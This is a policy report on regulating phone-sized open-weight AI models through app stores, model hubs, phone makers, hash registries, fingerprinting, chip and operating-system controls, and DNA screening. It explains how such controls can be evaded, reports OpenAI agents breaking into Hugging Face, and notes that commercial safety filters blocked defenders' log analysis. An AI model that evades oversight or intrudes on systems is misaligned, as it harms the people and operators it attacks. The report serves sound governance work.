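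App stores can carry out this duty by checking documents, without testing the model. But the duty covers only labels, so an app could pass while containing a model that is good at hacking. The rules also apply only to services for the public, so they don't cover someone who loads a model for private use.

Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in December 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against it on free-speech grounds. The judge compared the law to requiring every bookshop to verify every customer's age at the door.

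A large part of the problem with the Texas law was that it covered nearly every app, including news and education apps. A duty to withhold a few models with proven dangerous abilities would be much narrower. But it would bar adults from getting those models, and developers would probably argue that publishing weights is a form of speech.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025, requires operating system makers to ask for a user's age during device setup and pass an age bracket to apps. This is a precedent for placing a duty on the operating system rather than the app store, so that it applies whichever store the user prefers.

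An EU ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. AI Forensics had warned in July that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. Hubs have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act, which can make a hosting company liable for illegal content that it knows about and doesn't act on quickly.

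### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to act against a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined.

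The withdrawal provision isn't limited to models with systemic risk. Its wording would let the Commission use it against any general-purpose model, including a phone-sized one far below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary, which would be hard if the provider had met its light duties.

The Commission has discussed this power but hasn't publicly used it against a named model. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the remark followed incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and that the Commission had sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers in late August. A false or incomplete answer can also lead to a fine.

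Article 93 applies only to providers, which makes it hard to use on open models that run on phones. If the Commission found a dangerous flaw in Qwen3.6 27B and asked Alibaba to withdraw it, Alibaba could delete its own download page. But PrismML, which converted the model into a phone version called Bonsai, probably isn't a provider, because the conversion took so little compute. The people who re-uploaded Bonsai did even less to the model. Bonsai could therefore stay online, and the Commission would have nobody to ask to withdraw it.

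The act may not cover an individual who shares a copy as a hobby, for another reason. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the act's definition of making a model available on the market, which includes free distribution but only "in the course of a commercial activity".

The Commission might then turn to Hugging Face under the Digital Services Act and argue that the remaining copies are illegal content. That argument might fail, because Alibaba's obligation to withdraw its model doesn't necessarily make it unlawful for others to share copies. Legislators could close this gap by letting the Commission order hubs and app stores to stop distributing a withdrawn model and its close copies.

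Withdrawal is much simpler for a model that a phone maker installs, because the maker can replace it in an update.

### Is it worth putting duties on gatekeepers?

A regulator could influence what runs on phones by dealing with two large app stores, a handful of model hubs and perhaps a dozen major phone makers, rather than policing hundreds of millions of individual users. Most users take whatever comes with the phone or appears near the top of a search. The stores, hubs and phone makers can also act on a model after its release, when a new test reveals a danger that its developer missed.

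#### Mirrors and copied files

The weakness of this kind of oversight is that people can get the same file elsewhere. When Civitai deleted its models, users saved thousands of them with only some storage space and a chat group. An open-weight language model is no harder to copy, and one small enough to run on a phone fits on a cheap memory stick.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals could strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering such models to everyone. Alternative archives are still tiny compared with Hugging Face. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only file-sharing archive that listed 33 open models on 30 November, against more than 3 million on Hugging Face.

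How much it helps to remove a model from hubs and app stores depends on the harm. Suppose 100,000 people would use a model for harassment or fraud if it were easy to install, and removing it deterred 95% of them. The remaining 5,000 would probably include the most persistent, but there would still be far fewer victims. If the danger is an attack that one skilled person could carry out, deterring the other 95,000 hardly matters, because finding a copy elsewhere is easy compared with planning the attack. Gatekeepers are therefore much better suited to limiting deepfakes, scams and spam, which phone-sized models can already produce well enough, than to preventing the catastrophes that frontier laws address.

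Model hubs, app stores and phone makers could still delay catastrophic misuse for a while by holding a model back before anyone has a copy. If a hub delays a new release for a two-week test, users can't mirror the weights during that time, but the hub can't prevent copying once it publishes them.

#### Apps from outside the stores

Android users can install apps from websites. In the EU, iPhone owners can use app stores other than Apple's. A web page can run a small model in the browser anywhere in the world. A strict rule for the two main app stores might push developers towards these routes.

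Extra steps put many people off, so the main stores would still matter. Apple also checks iPhone apps for malware and other basic problems before another store can offer them, and in 2025 Google announced plans to make developers verify their identity even for Android apps from outside its store. Neither measure tests AI models, but a verified identity would at least give the authorities someone to contact about a dangerous app. For models in a browser, only the website or the host of the weights could apply a check.

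#### The cost of sharing models openly

If Hugging Face had to review every upload before publishing it, students and hobbyists could wait weeks to share a harmless experiment. The company might also delete anything doubtful to avoid liability.

In July 2026, while Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models, the safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests for help analysing the logs. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A rule requiring hubs to remove every model with hacking skills could have taken that option away from defenders.

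The burden would be lighter if duties grew with a model's popularity. A hub could publish most uploads immediately, then ask the uploader for test results when a model passed, say, 100,000 downloads a month. If the uploader had none, the hub could run its own tests and restrict access to the model until they were done. This threshold would cover the repackaged one-bit Bonsai, which had 490,222 downloads in a month, but almost certainly not a student's experiment.

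This rule would take effect only after a model had been downloaded 100,000 times. Uploaders could also spread a model over several pages to keep each one below the limit, unless the hub recognised the copies and added up their downloads. For new models from large developers, which are likely to become popular, the hub could ask for results before release. For everyone else, a late check may be acceptable because it keeps uploads unrestricted.

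#### More power for a few companies

Anyone who can refuse a dangerous model can also refuse a competitor's model or a politically awkward one. Apple and Google make their own AI models for phones. Nvidia, which would own the largest hub, Hugging Face, also publishes open models. Huang has promised in a blog post that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips, but that promise isn't legally binding.

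Hugging Face has already made one decision that looked political. It removed models that produced songs in the voice of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, while similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder justified one removal by citing another program's licence terms, which ruled out political uses.

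Model hubs, app stores and phone makers can already refuse models largely at their own discretion. A law could limit this discretion by naming the abilities that justify refusal, having a public body decide the hard cases, and requiring the company to give reasons and hear appeals. The Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to explain many of their removals. But if a law lists specific abilities, a government could later add a category that has more to do with dissent than with safety.

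#### Competition law in the EU

A duty on Apple and Google to keep models off phones would be in tension with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires both companies to let people install third-party apps and app stores. Under Article 6(4), they may take measures to protect the phone's hardware and operating system, but only if strictly necessary and proportionate. A model that writes convincing scam messages doesn't damage the phone it runs on, so Apple would struggle to use this exception to block a rival store that offered it.

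Legislators could avoid the conflict by placing the same duty on every store. Small stores couldn't afford to test models themselves, so a public body would need to run the tests and send all stores the same list of models to refuse. Rival stores would then have to refuse those models because of the law, and Apple would have no say.

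## Identifying a model by its hash or fingerprint

A shared list of models to refuse works only if a hub or store can tell whether a file is on it. Names don't help, because anyone can rename a file before uploading it. A file's hash identifies an exact copy with near certainty but won't match if the file changes at all. Researchers are therefore developing model fingerprints, which are traits of a model's weights or behaviour that should survive such changes. Fingerprints can identify many altered models, but they can be wrong.

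### How a hash works

SHA-256, the usual hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file unpredictably changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a hub held 3 million different files, the chance that any two shared a hash by accident would be about 4 in 10^65.

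A registry of model hashes would be a simple table that pairs each hash with facts about the model, such as its developer, the tests it had passed and any decision to bar it. A store that received a 4 GB model could compute the hash in seconds and look it up, without running the model.

### Approved lists and barred lists

A regulator could use the registry as an approved list, where stores may distribute only the files in it, or as a barred list, where they may distribute any file except those in it.

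Exact hashes work well for a list of approved models. If someone alters a tested model, for instance by removing its safeguards, the hash no longer matches and the store refuses the file. The developer wants a match, so it has an incentive to submit the exact file it plans to ship.

If the store uses a barred list instead, the altered file also fails to match, but the store lets it through. This can happen even when the uploader isn't trying to evade the list, because people routinely quantize and fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, and every new version has a new hash.

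Bonsai 27B has several hashes because it is distributed as several different files. PrismML's *Bonsai* documentation describes two file formats, GGUF for many kinds of computer and MLX for Apple's chips. LM Studio Community made its own GGUF file by converting PrismML's unpacked version.

| File | Size | Same hash as PrismML's one-bit GGUF file? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain re-upload of that file | 3.8 GB | Yes |
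| LM Studio Community's conversion | 3.8 GB | Only if every byte happens to be the same |
| PrismML's one-bit MLX version | About 3.9 GB | No |
| PrismML's unpacked one-bit version | About 54 GB | No |
| PrismML's ternary GGUF version | About 7.2 GB | No |

All but the last row contain the same one-bit model.

The registry would also need frequent updates. PrismML announced Bonsai 27B on 14 July 2026, and its Hugging Face collection, *Bonsai 27B*, shows changes to the two GGUF pages on 17 and 18 July. Those changes may have affected only the descriptions, but any correction to the weights would have produced a new hash. In November PrismML released a third generation, built on a newer Qwen model, according to its *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*. The new model is 5.9 GB, the same size as the first ternary version, so file size wouldn't distinguish them.

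Under an approved list, PrismML could manage this by submitting a few hashes with each release, and a phone maker could do the same for its built-in models. The list would be far more disruptive on a hub where students and hobbyists share millions of files.

A blocklist of exact hashes still has some value because casual users tend to download popular files unchanged. Blocking the hash of LM Studio Community's copy of Bonsai could stop most of its downloads, at least until someone uploaded another version.

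### Signed model files

A matching hash proves a file is unchanged only if the hash came from a reliable source. An attacker who takes over a download page could replace both the model and the hash beside it. Attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in how people share open models, according to *Position*, a paper on the model supply chain.

Digital signatures solve this problem. The developer publishes a public key, keeps the matching secret key, and uses the secret key to sign the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from that developer and that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

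The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes how it works. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signing program lists each file with its hash and signs the whole list, so replacing any file invalidates the signature. The program stores the signature in a separate file and doesn't change the model.

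A signature can cover more than the file's origin. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes three kinds of signed statement: that a model has a certain hash, that someone made it by a certain process from certain inputs, and that it has a certain property, such as a benchmark score. An approved list could use the last kind. A public testing body could sign a statement that the file with a given hash had passed its hacking test on a given date, and any store in the world could check it without contacting the testing body.

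A signature proves who made a claim, but the claim can still be false. People who catch a signer lying can stop trusting that signer. A signature also covers only one version of a model. CoSAI wants developers to sign every quantized, fine-tuned or distilled version separately, and ideally to include the parent's signature, which would make a model's ancestry much easier to trace when everyone cooperates. But a developer who wants to hide a model's parent would leave the parent's signature out.

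Nvidia signs models just before publishing them. CoSAI recommends also signing them at the end of training, because an insider could tamper with a model before publication.

Signing is voluntary and far from universal. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model hub. The site automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, and recorded the event in a public log. Competing formats include one from C2PA, a group better known for labelling photos and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers fine-tuned models and new versions.

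Hashes can also show which model produced an output. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights at the start of each run, on protected server hardware, and ties every recorded answer to that hash. Running open weights on a phone in one's own software produces no such record.

### Fingerprints in a model's weights and internal representations

To recognise an altered model, a tester has to measure how similar it is to the original. The obvious way is to compare the two sets of weights number by number. HuRef, a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues, instead compares combinations of weights that stay the same when a model is disguised in some simple ways.

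Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare what happens inside the models when they read the same text. They give both models about 200 samples and record the internal numbers that each produces, called its representations. For each model, they then make a table of how alike its representations of every pair of samples are. After adjusting both tables for their averages, they multiply them entry by entry and add up the results, which gives the "overlap" in this formula:

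similarity = overlap of A and B ÷ √(overlap of A with itself × overlap of B with itself)

A score of 1 means the pattern of similarity among the samples is the same in both models, and a score near 0 means the patterns are unrelated. The size of the tables depends only on the number of samples, so the method can compare models of different sizes.

Zhang and colleagues tested all three approaches on models that other developers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 7B:

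| Fine-tuned model | Further training, in tokens | Direct comparison of weights | HuRef's measure | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.011 | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |

The direct comparison fails after fairly light fine-tuning, and HuRef's measure fails after heavy fine-tuning. REEF can still identify Llemma as a derivative of Llama 2, even though Llemma's further training was about a third as long as Llama 2's original training. Pruned versions of Llama 2 had REEF similarity scores of at least 0.93. The average score was 0.96 for a set of derived models that included a 4-bit version, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models.

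Calculating error rates from these scores requires choosing a cutoff for how similar two models must be to count as related. A cutoff of 0.8 would have separated the derived and unrelated models in most of these tests. But one model that combined the abilities of several others scored only 0.67 and 0.62 against two of its sources, so that cutoff would have missed its link to both.

Newer fingerprinting methods work well after moderate quantization. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tests a fingerprint based on large-scale patterns in the weights. Its score stayed at 0.999 or above after storing a Qwen model at 8 or 4 bits, pruning up to 30% of its weights, or merging two related models. A second, finer measure, which shows how much a model has changed, fell from 0.947 at 8 bits to 0.357 at 4 bits. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a fingerprint whose score stayed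 close to 1 on every fine-tuned model in its tests. It also reports that HuRef's measure survived quantization on most models but was unstable on one.

Neither REEF nor *Who Built This Model?* shows how well a fingerprint would work on Bonsai, which uses only about one bit per parameter. Bonsai would make a good test case because its ancestry isn't in doubt.

### Testing whether two models share an origin

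A regulator that bars a model will want to know how often a test for identifying it gives a wrong result. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with a precise error rate. The method uses the random numbers that developers fill a new model with before training. Each layer contains thousands of small computing units, and the random numbers determine which unit ends up doing what. Two models trained from separate random starts will have different arrangements of units, even if they are trained on the same text. A fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's arrangement.

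The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models share an origin, the 500th unit in a layer of one will tend to match the 500th unit in the same layer of the other. If they don't, the matches will be in random order. The test's p-value is the probability of finding an order at least this regular if the models were unrelated.

They tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. In the examples they list, the p-values were below 10^-307 for related models and between 0.16 and 0.88 for unrelated ones. Llemma was among the related models. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test didn't link them.

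The exact p-values depend on assumptions about how the developer trained the model, and someone could break those assumptions by disguising the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that doesn't need them and also works across different architectures. Its results aren't guaranteed to be valid p-values, but they behaved like them on 141 unrelated pairs. It could also show which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it pruned that model to make the phone-sized Llama 3.2 3B.

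### Comparing what models write

These tests require the weights. A tester who can only send a model questions, perhaps because an app encrypts the file, has to compare outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random fragments of text and count how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models also match sometimes, so the researchers compare the suspect with a set of other models, called controls. They classify the suspect as derived from the supposed parent only if it matches the parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

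The test was run on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 fragments per model, it found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. With more fragments, it found more derived models but also produced more false matches, because it began to pick up similarities unrelated to ancestry. For example, two medical models trained separately on similar text can give similar answers.

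The accuracy of the matches depends heavily on the choice of controls. When the researchers picked only four controls at random from the more varied of their two collections, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct. They also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem on a large hub. Suppose that 3,000 of a hub's 3 million models derive from a barred one, and that a test finds 85% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag 2,550 derived models and 2,997 unrelated ones, so more than half of the accused developers would have done nothing wrong. Hubs have the weights, so they should use weight tests instead. A weight test that wrongly flagged one model in a billion would probably flag no unrelated models.

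Researchers have tried to make output tests more reliable. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short list of possible parent models, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the list includes all the true ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests based on a model's output, but the tester needs the original developer's training data, which few companies want to disclose. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out that output tests are still generally less dependable because a model's answers vary more than its weights do.

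### Distilled models

Distillation is much harder to detect than quantization or fine-tuning, because a student trained from scratch shares no weights with its teacher. Zhu and colleagues' test by definition treats such a student and its teacher as independent. *Who Built This Model?* reports a nearly perfect score for a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but compares it with the Alibaba Qwen model that DeepSeek started from, not with R1, the teacher that supplied the training text. A registry using this fingerprint would link the student to Qwen but not to R1, from which it learned its reasoning.

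Some newer tests look for the teacher's influence in the student's writing. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether a suspected teacher predicts the student's answers better than other models do. The tester needs questions similar to those used in the distillation, and an outsider may not know what those were.

A teacher model's developer can also plant a signal in the model's output. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), the teacher slightly favours certain words, chosen so that any student model trained on its text will favour them too. The developer can later test whether a suspected student favours those words. This works only if the developer planted the signal before anyone copied the output.

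*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning can make current watermarks for tracing a model's text undetectable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that people can get around model-tracing tools in general, but that these tools are often still informative.

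| Method | What the tester needs | Where it works | Where it fails or weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The file | Unchanged copies | Any change at all |
| HuRef's measure | Weights | Light fine-tuning, most quantization | Heavy fine-tuning |
| REEF | Weights | Heavy fine-tuning, pruning, 4-bit quantization | Some models combined from several sources |
| Zhu and colleagues' tests | Weights | Heavy fine-tuning, pruning | Distillation |
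| Nikolić and colleagues' test | Answers to questions | Most fine-tuned models | Separately trained models for the same specialised task |
| Planted signals | The developer's preparation | Distillation | Models released without a signal |

Fingerprints could therefore extend a barred list to many quantized and fine-tuned copies, but a distilled student would usually need its own entry.

### Hash lists for child-abuse images

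The closest precedent is the detection of known images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which computes a code from an image's visual pattern instead of its exact bytes, so a resized or slightly edited copy gets nearly the same code. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States keep lists of codes for known images, and online services compare uploads against these lists. American law requires services to report such material when they find it but doesn't require them to search for it.

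These services check images on their own servers. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would move part of the check onto the iPhone. The phone would compare each photo with a list of known abuse images before uploading the photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage. An image could be on the list only if child-safety organisations under at least two governments had supplied it. Apple would learn nothing about a user's matches until there were about 30 of them, and a person would then check them before anyone reported the user. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

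Privacy groups and security researchers objected that a government could make Apple add other images to the list, such as political ones. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software from the iPhone's operating system and produced unrelated images that had the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted software wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a campaign group, Apple said that scanning private data would give attackers new openings, and that looking for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

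#### Where the comparison fails

An image that matches the list is almost certainly the same picture, with the same victim and legal status, but a derived model can be quite different from its parent. Compression may have removed the dangerous ability, or further training may have added one. The law may also treat the derived model as new, as the EU does when the modification is large enough. A fingerprint match therefore proves which model it came from but doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

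Checking a match also takes much longer for a model. A trained reviewer can recognise an abuse image in seconds, but properly testing what a model can do may take days or weeks.

Apple's threshold of 30 matches can't be used for language models either. It made false accusations extremely unlikely because 30 of one person's photos would have to match by accident. A phone might hold only one language model, so a single comparison would decide the case.

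Outsiders could check a list of models more easily than a list of abuse images. Possessing abuse images is a crime, so outsiders have to trust the organisations that keep those lists. Independent researchers could download a listed open-weight model and test whether it belonged on the list, as long as the law allowed them to keep a copy.

### Who keeps the list, and what a false match costs

A public testing body would be a natural choice to keep the list, because it would already have the evidence for each entry and, unlike Apple, Google or Nvidia, would have no models of its own to favour. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are candidates. Apple's rule about two governments would be worth copying, since it would stop one country from quietly adding a model for political reasons.

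Whether to publish the list is a harder choice. Developers can't challenge an entry they don't know about, and the public can't spot political abuse of a secret list. But a public list would tell people which models are most dangerous, and they could use the hashes to search for surviving copies, as users did after Civitai's removals. The list's keeper could publish the reasons for each entry and give the hashes only to hubs and stores, though determined people could probably work out many of the hashes.

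A developer whose model matched an entry could appeal on several grounds. It might argue that the model isn't derived from the barred one. An independent tester could then compare the weights in confidence, and the developer could support its case with training records. A developer that admits the ancestry might argue that its version lacks the dangerous ability, which would require a new capability test. It might also argue that defences have improved since the keeper added the entry. If entries expired unless the keeper renewed them, old decisions wouldn't last by default.

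The harm a mistake does depends on whether the list is of approved or barred models. On an approved list, a false match is practically impossible, and the usual mistake is to delay a harmless new version until someone registers it. On a barred list that uses fingerprints, a false match could remove a start-up's only product from every store at once. Nikolić and colleagues note that a company whose model is wrongly linked to a problematic parent model might face legal action or have to retrain it.

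A correct match can do as much damage if the entry is too broad. If a regulator barred Qwen3.6 27B and everything derived from it, the ban would cover Bonsai and every harmless fine-tuned version, including those for translation or medical notes.

Stores should therefore block exact copies of barred models automatically but treat a fingerprint match only as a reason to look closer. The hub could delay publishing a new upload until a person had reviewed the match. An app that people already rely on should usually stay up during the review, unless the barred model is dangerous enough to justify the interruption. The keeper should have a deadline for each review, since a small company could run out of money while it waits.

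## What remains once a model is offline: the device, the user and the harmful act

Stores and hubs can check a model only while the file passes through them. Once someone copies it to a phone, a government can still try to control the phone, punish the user, or guard the other things a crime requires, such as a bank account or a pathogen.

### Controls built into chips

Most proposals for controlling AI through hardware concern the chips in data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. That processor could confirm roughly where the chip is, count the operations used to train a model, or block large jobs that lack a current licence. It could also encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards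 in place. If someone forced the enclosure open, the system would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Those that work today are mostly administrative, such as cloud companies' billing records, inspections and export controls. Counting operations securely on the chip itself still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough chips would have the feature.

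Some of today's monitoring tools work only because data centres are so large. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, which a power meter can easily detect. A phone running Bonsai continuously would use about 0.25 kWh a day, which looks like ordinary charging.

#### Why phones are harder to control

To evade chip controls in a data centre, an attacker has to defeat them on many chips. Ansari thinks a government laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but not the thousands needed to train a frontier model. Running a phone-sized model takes only one device, which could be a phone with its controls disabled or any laptop made before the rule took effect.

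Ansari argues that hardware controls needn't be unbreakable, as long as evading them costs most people more than complying. That is realistic when the controls apply to a company with a billion dollars' worth of chips, but someone running a phone-sized model can evade them for the price of a second-hand computer.

Phones already have protected areas that keep payment keys and fingerprints away from other software. Ansari thinks a newer design from the chip company Arm might help monitor models on such devices, but warns that researchers keep finding flaws in the existing protected areas.

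The circuits that run a language model on a phone also handle photos, games and live captions, so a cap on operations would restrict all of them. Even if a chip could detect a language model, it couldn't detect what the user meant to do with the answer. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software flaws, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. They expect their system to govern only the most compute-intensive models, and they would rely on the intelligence services to deal with terrorists who use ordinary hardware.

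Controls on models in use are closer to being ready, though mainly for models on company servers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that 15 of 20 such controls could build on products already in commercial use. Its ratings are based on evidence from four vendors and don't cover models that people run on their own hardware. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards inside a model, leaving only those on the platform that runs it, which on a phone is the operating system.

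### What an operating-system check would cost

An operating system could check model files against a list of banned ones, much as Google's Play Protect already checks Android apps for malware. The phone could download the list, check files against it locally and refuse to load a match without reporting it to anyone, so users would lose little privacy. But an app could encrypt or slightly alter the weights and run them with its own software, so the check would mainly stop people who weren't trying to get around it.

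An operating system could go further and scan users' prompts and the model's answers. It could then detect a dangerous request to any model, listed or not, but it would also scan medical worries, legal problems and unsent letters. Many people run models offline to keep such things private.

False alarms would be a serious problem too. If a billion phones each handled ten prompts a day and the filter wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. Apple gave up its 2021 plan to scan iPhone photos even though the scan would only have looked for known images. A prompt filter would have a harder task, because it would have to classify new text.

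A government could instead require phones to run only approved models. Apple already controls much of what iPhone owners can install. But people can put a different operating system on most computers and some Android phones, so the law would also have to ban unlocked devices. A programmer could then no longer run a home-made model on their own computer.

Other countries might object as well. Ansari expects countries that import AI chips to resist any system that lets a few chip-producing states switch the chips off remotely. Controls on phones could meet the same resistance, because two American companies write the operating systems for most phones.

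Of these options, only the local check against a short list seems worth its cost, and it would do little against a determined criminal.

### Punishing the user

Laws against harmful acts apply whatever the size of the model, or if no model was used. American wire fraud law covers anyone who uses electronic communications in a scheme to cheat people out of money, whether a person or a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the messages. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence even to create such an image of an adult, so it can apply to a picture that never leaves the phone. American law on biological weapons covers possession, attempts and conspiracies, with sentences of up to life in prison.

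A crime committed with the help of an offline model still leaves some evidence. A fraud leaves messages and bank transfers, and police who seize the phone may find the model and its saved conversations.

Criminal law can also apply to people who supply the means for a crime. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a bill that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covers only people whose instructions knowingly help someone commit a crime. A similar rule for AI would punish someone who gave a model to a person they knew was planning an attack, but not a developer who published it for everyone.

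Punishment works best against people who offend repeatedly and fear prison. Arresting a fraud gang after it has cheated a hundred people can still protect many others. A mass-casualty attack is catastrophic on the first offence, and no sentence or compensation can undo it. Petrie and colleagues also point out that terrorist organisations may be indifferent to punishment.

Preparing such an attack is already a crime, so police can arrest a plotter before the attack if someone warns them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes give that warning. Puri notes that OpenAI has closed accounts that used its models for cyberattacks, and he thinks this makes offline models more attractive to criminals.

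### DNA synthesis as a bottleneck

A model can explain how to make a pathogen, but the user still has to obtain materials, equipment and practical skill. One of those materials is custom DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialized companies. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. This check works the same way whether the customer got help from a frontier model, a model on a phone or a textbook.

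American rules on screening nucleic acid synthesis orders changed last month. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the earlier policy, which required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

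Under NSTM-6, federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

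The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A newly bought machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This kind of device control would fail on a phone, but it is practical for a synthesiser because the machine has only one function, relatively few people own one, and software can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones.

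#### Gaps in the screening rules

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) identify other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that someone could spread an order for short fragments across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't cover synthesisers already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money for its new duties.

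Only Congress can extend the screening requirement to everyone. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every supplier with American customers and test whether the screening works. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter supporting such a law, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American DNA companies. NTI wants legislators to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation.

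Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that a broad American law could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

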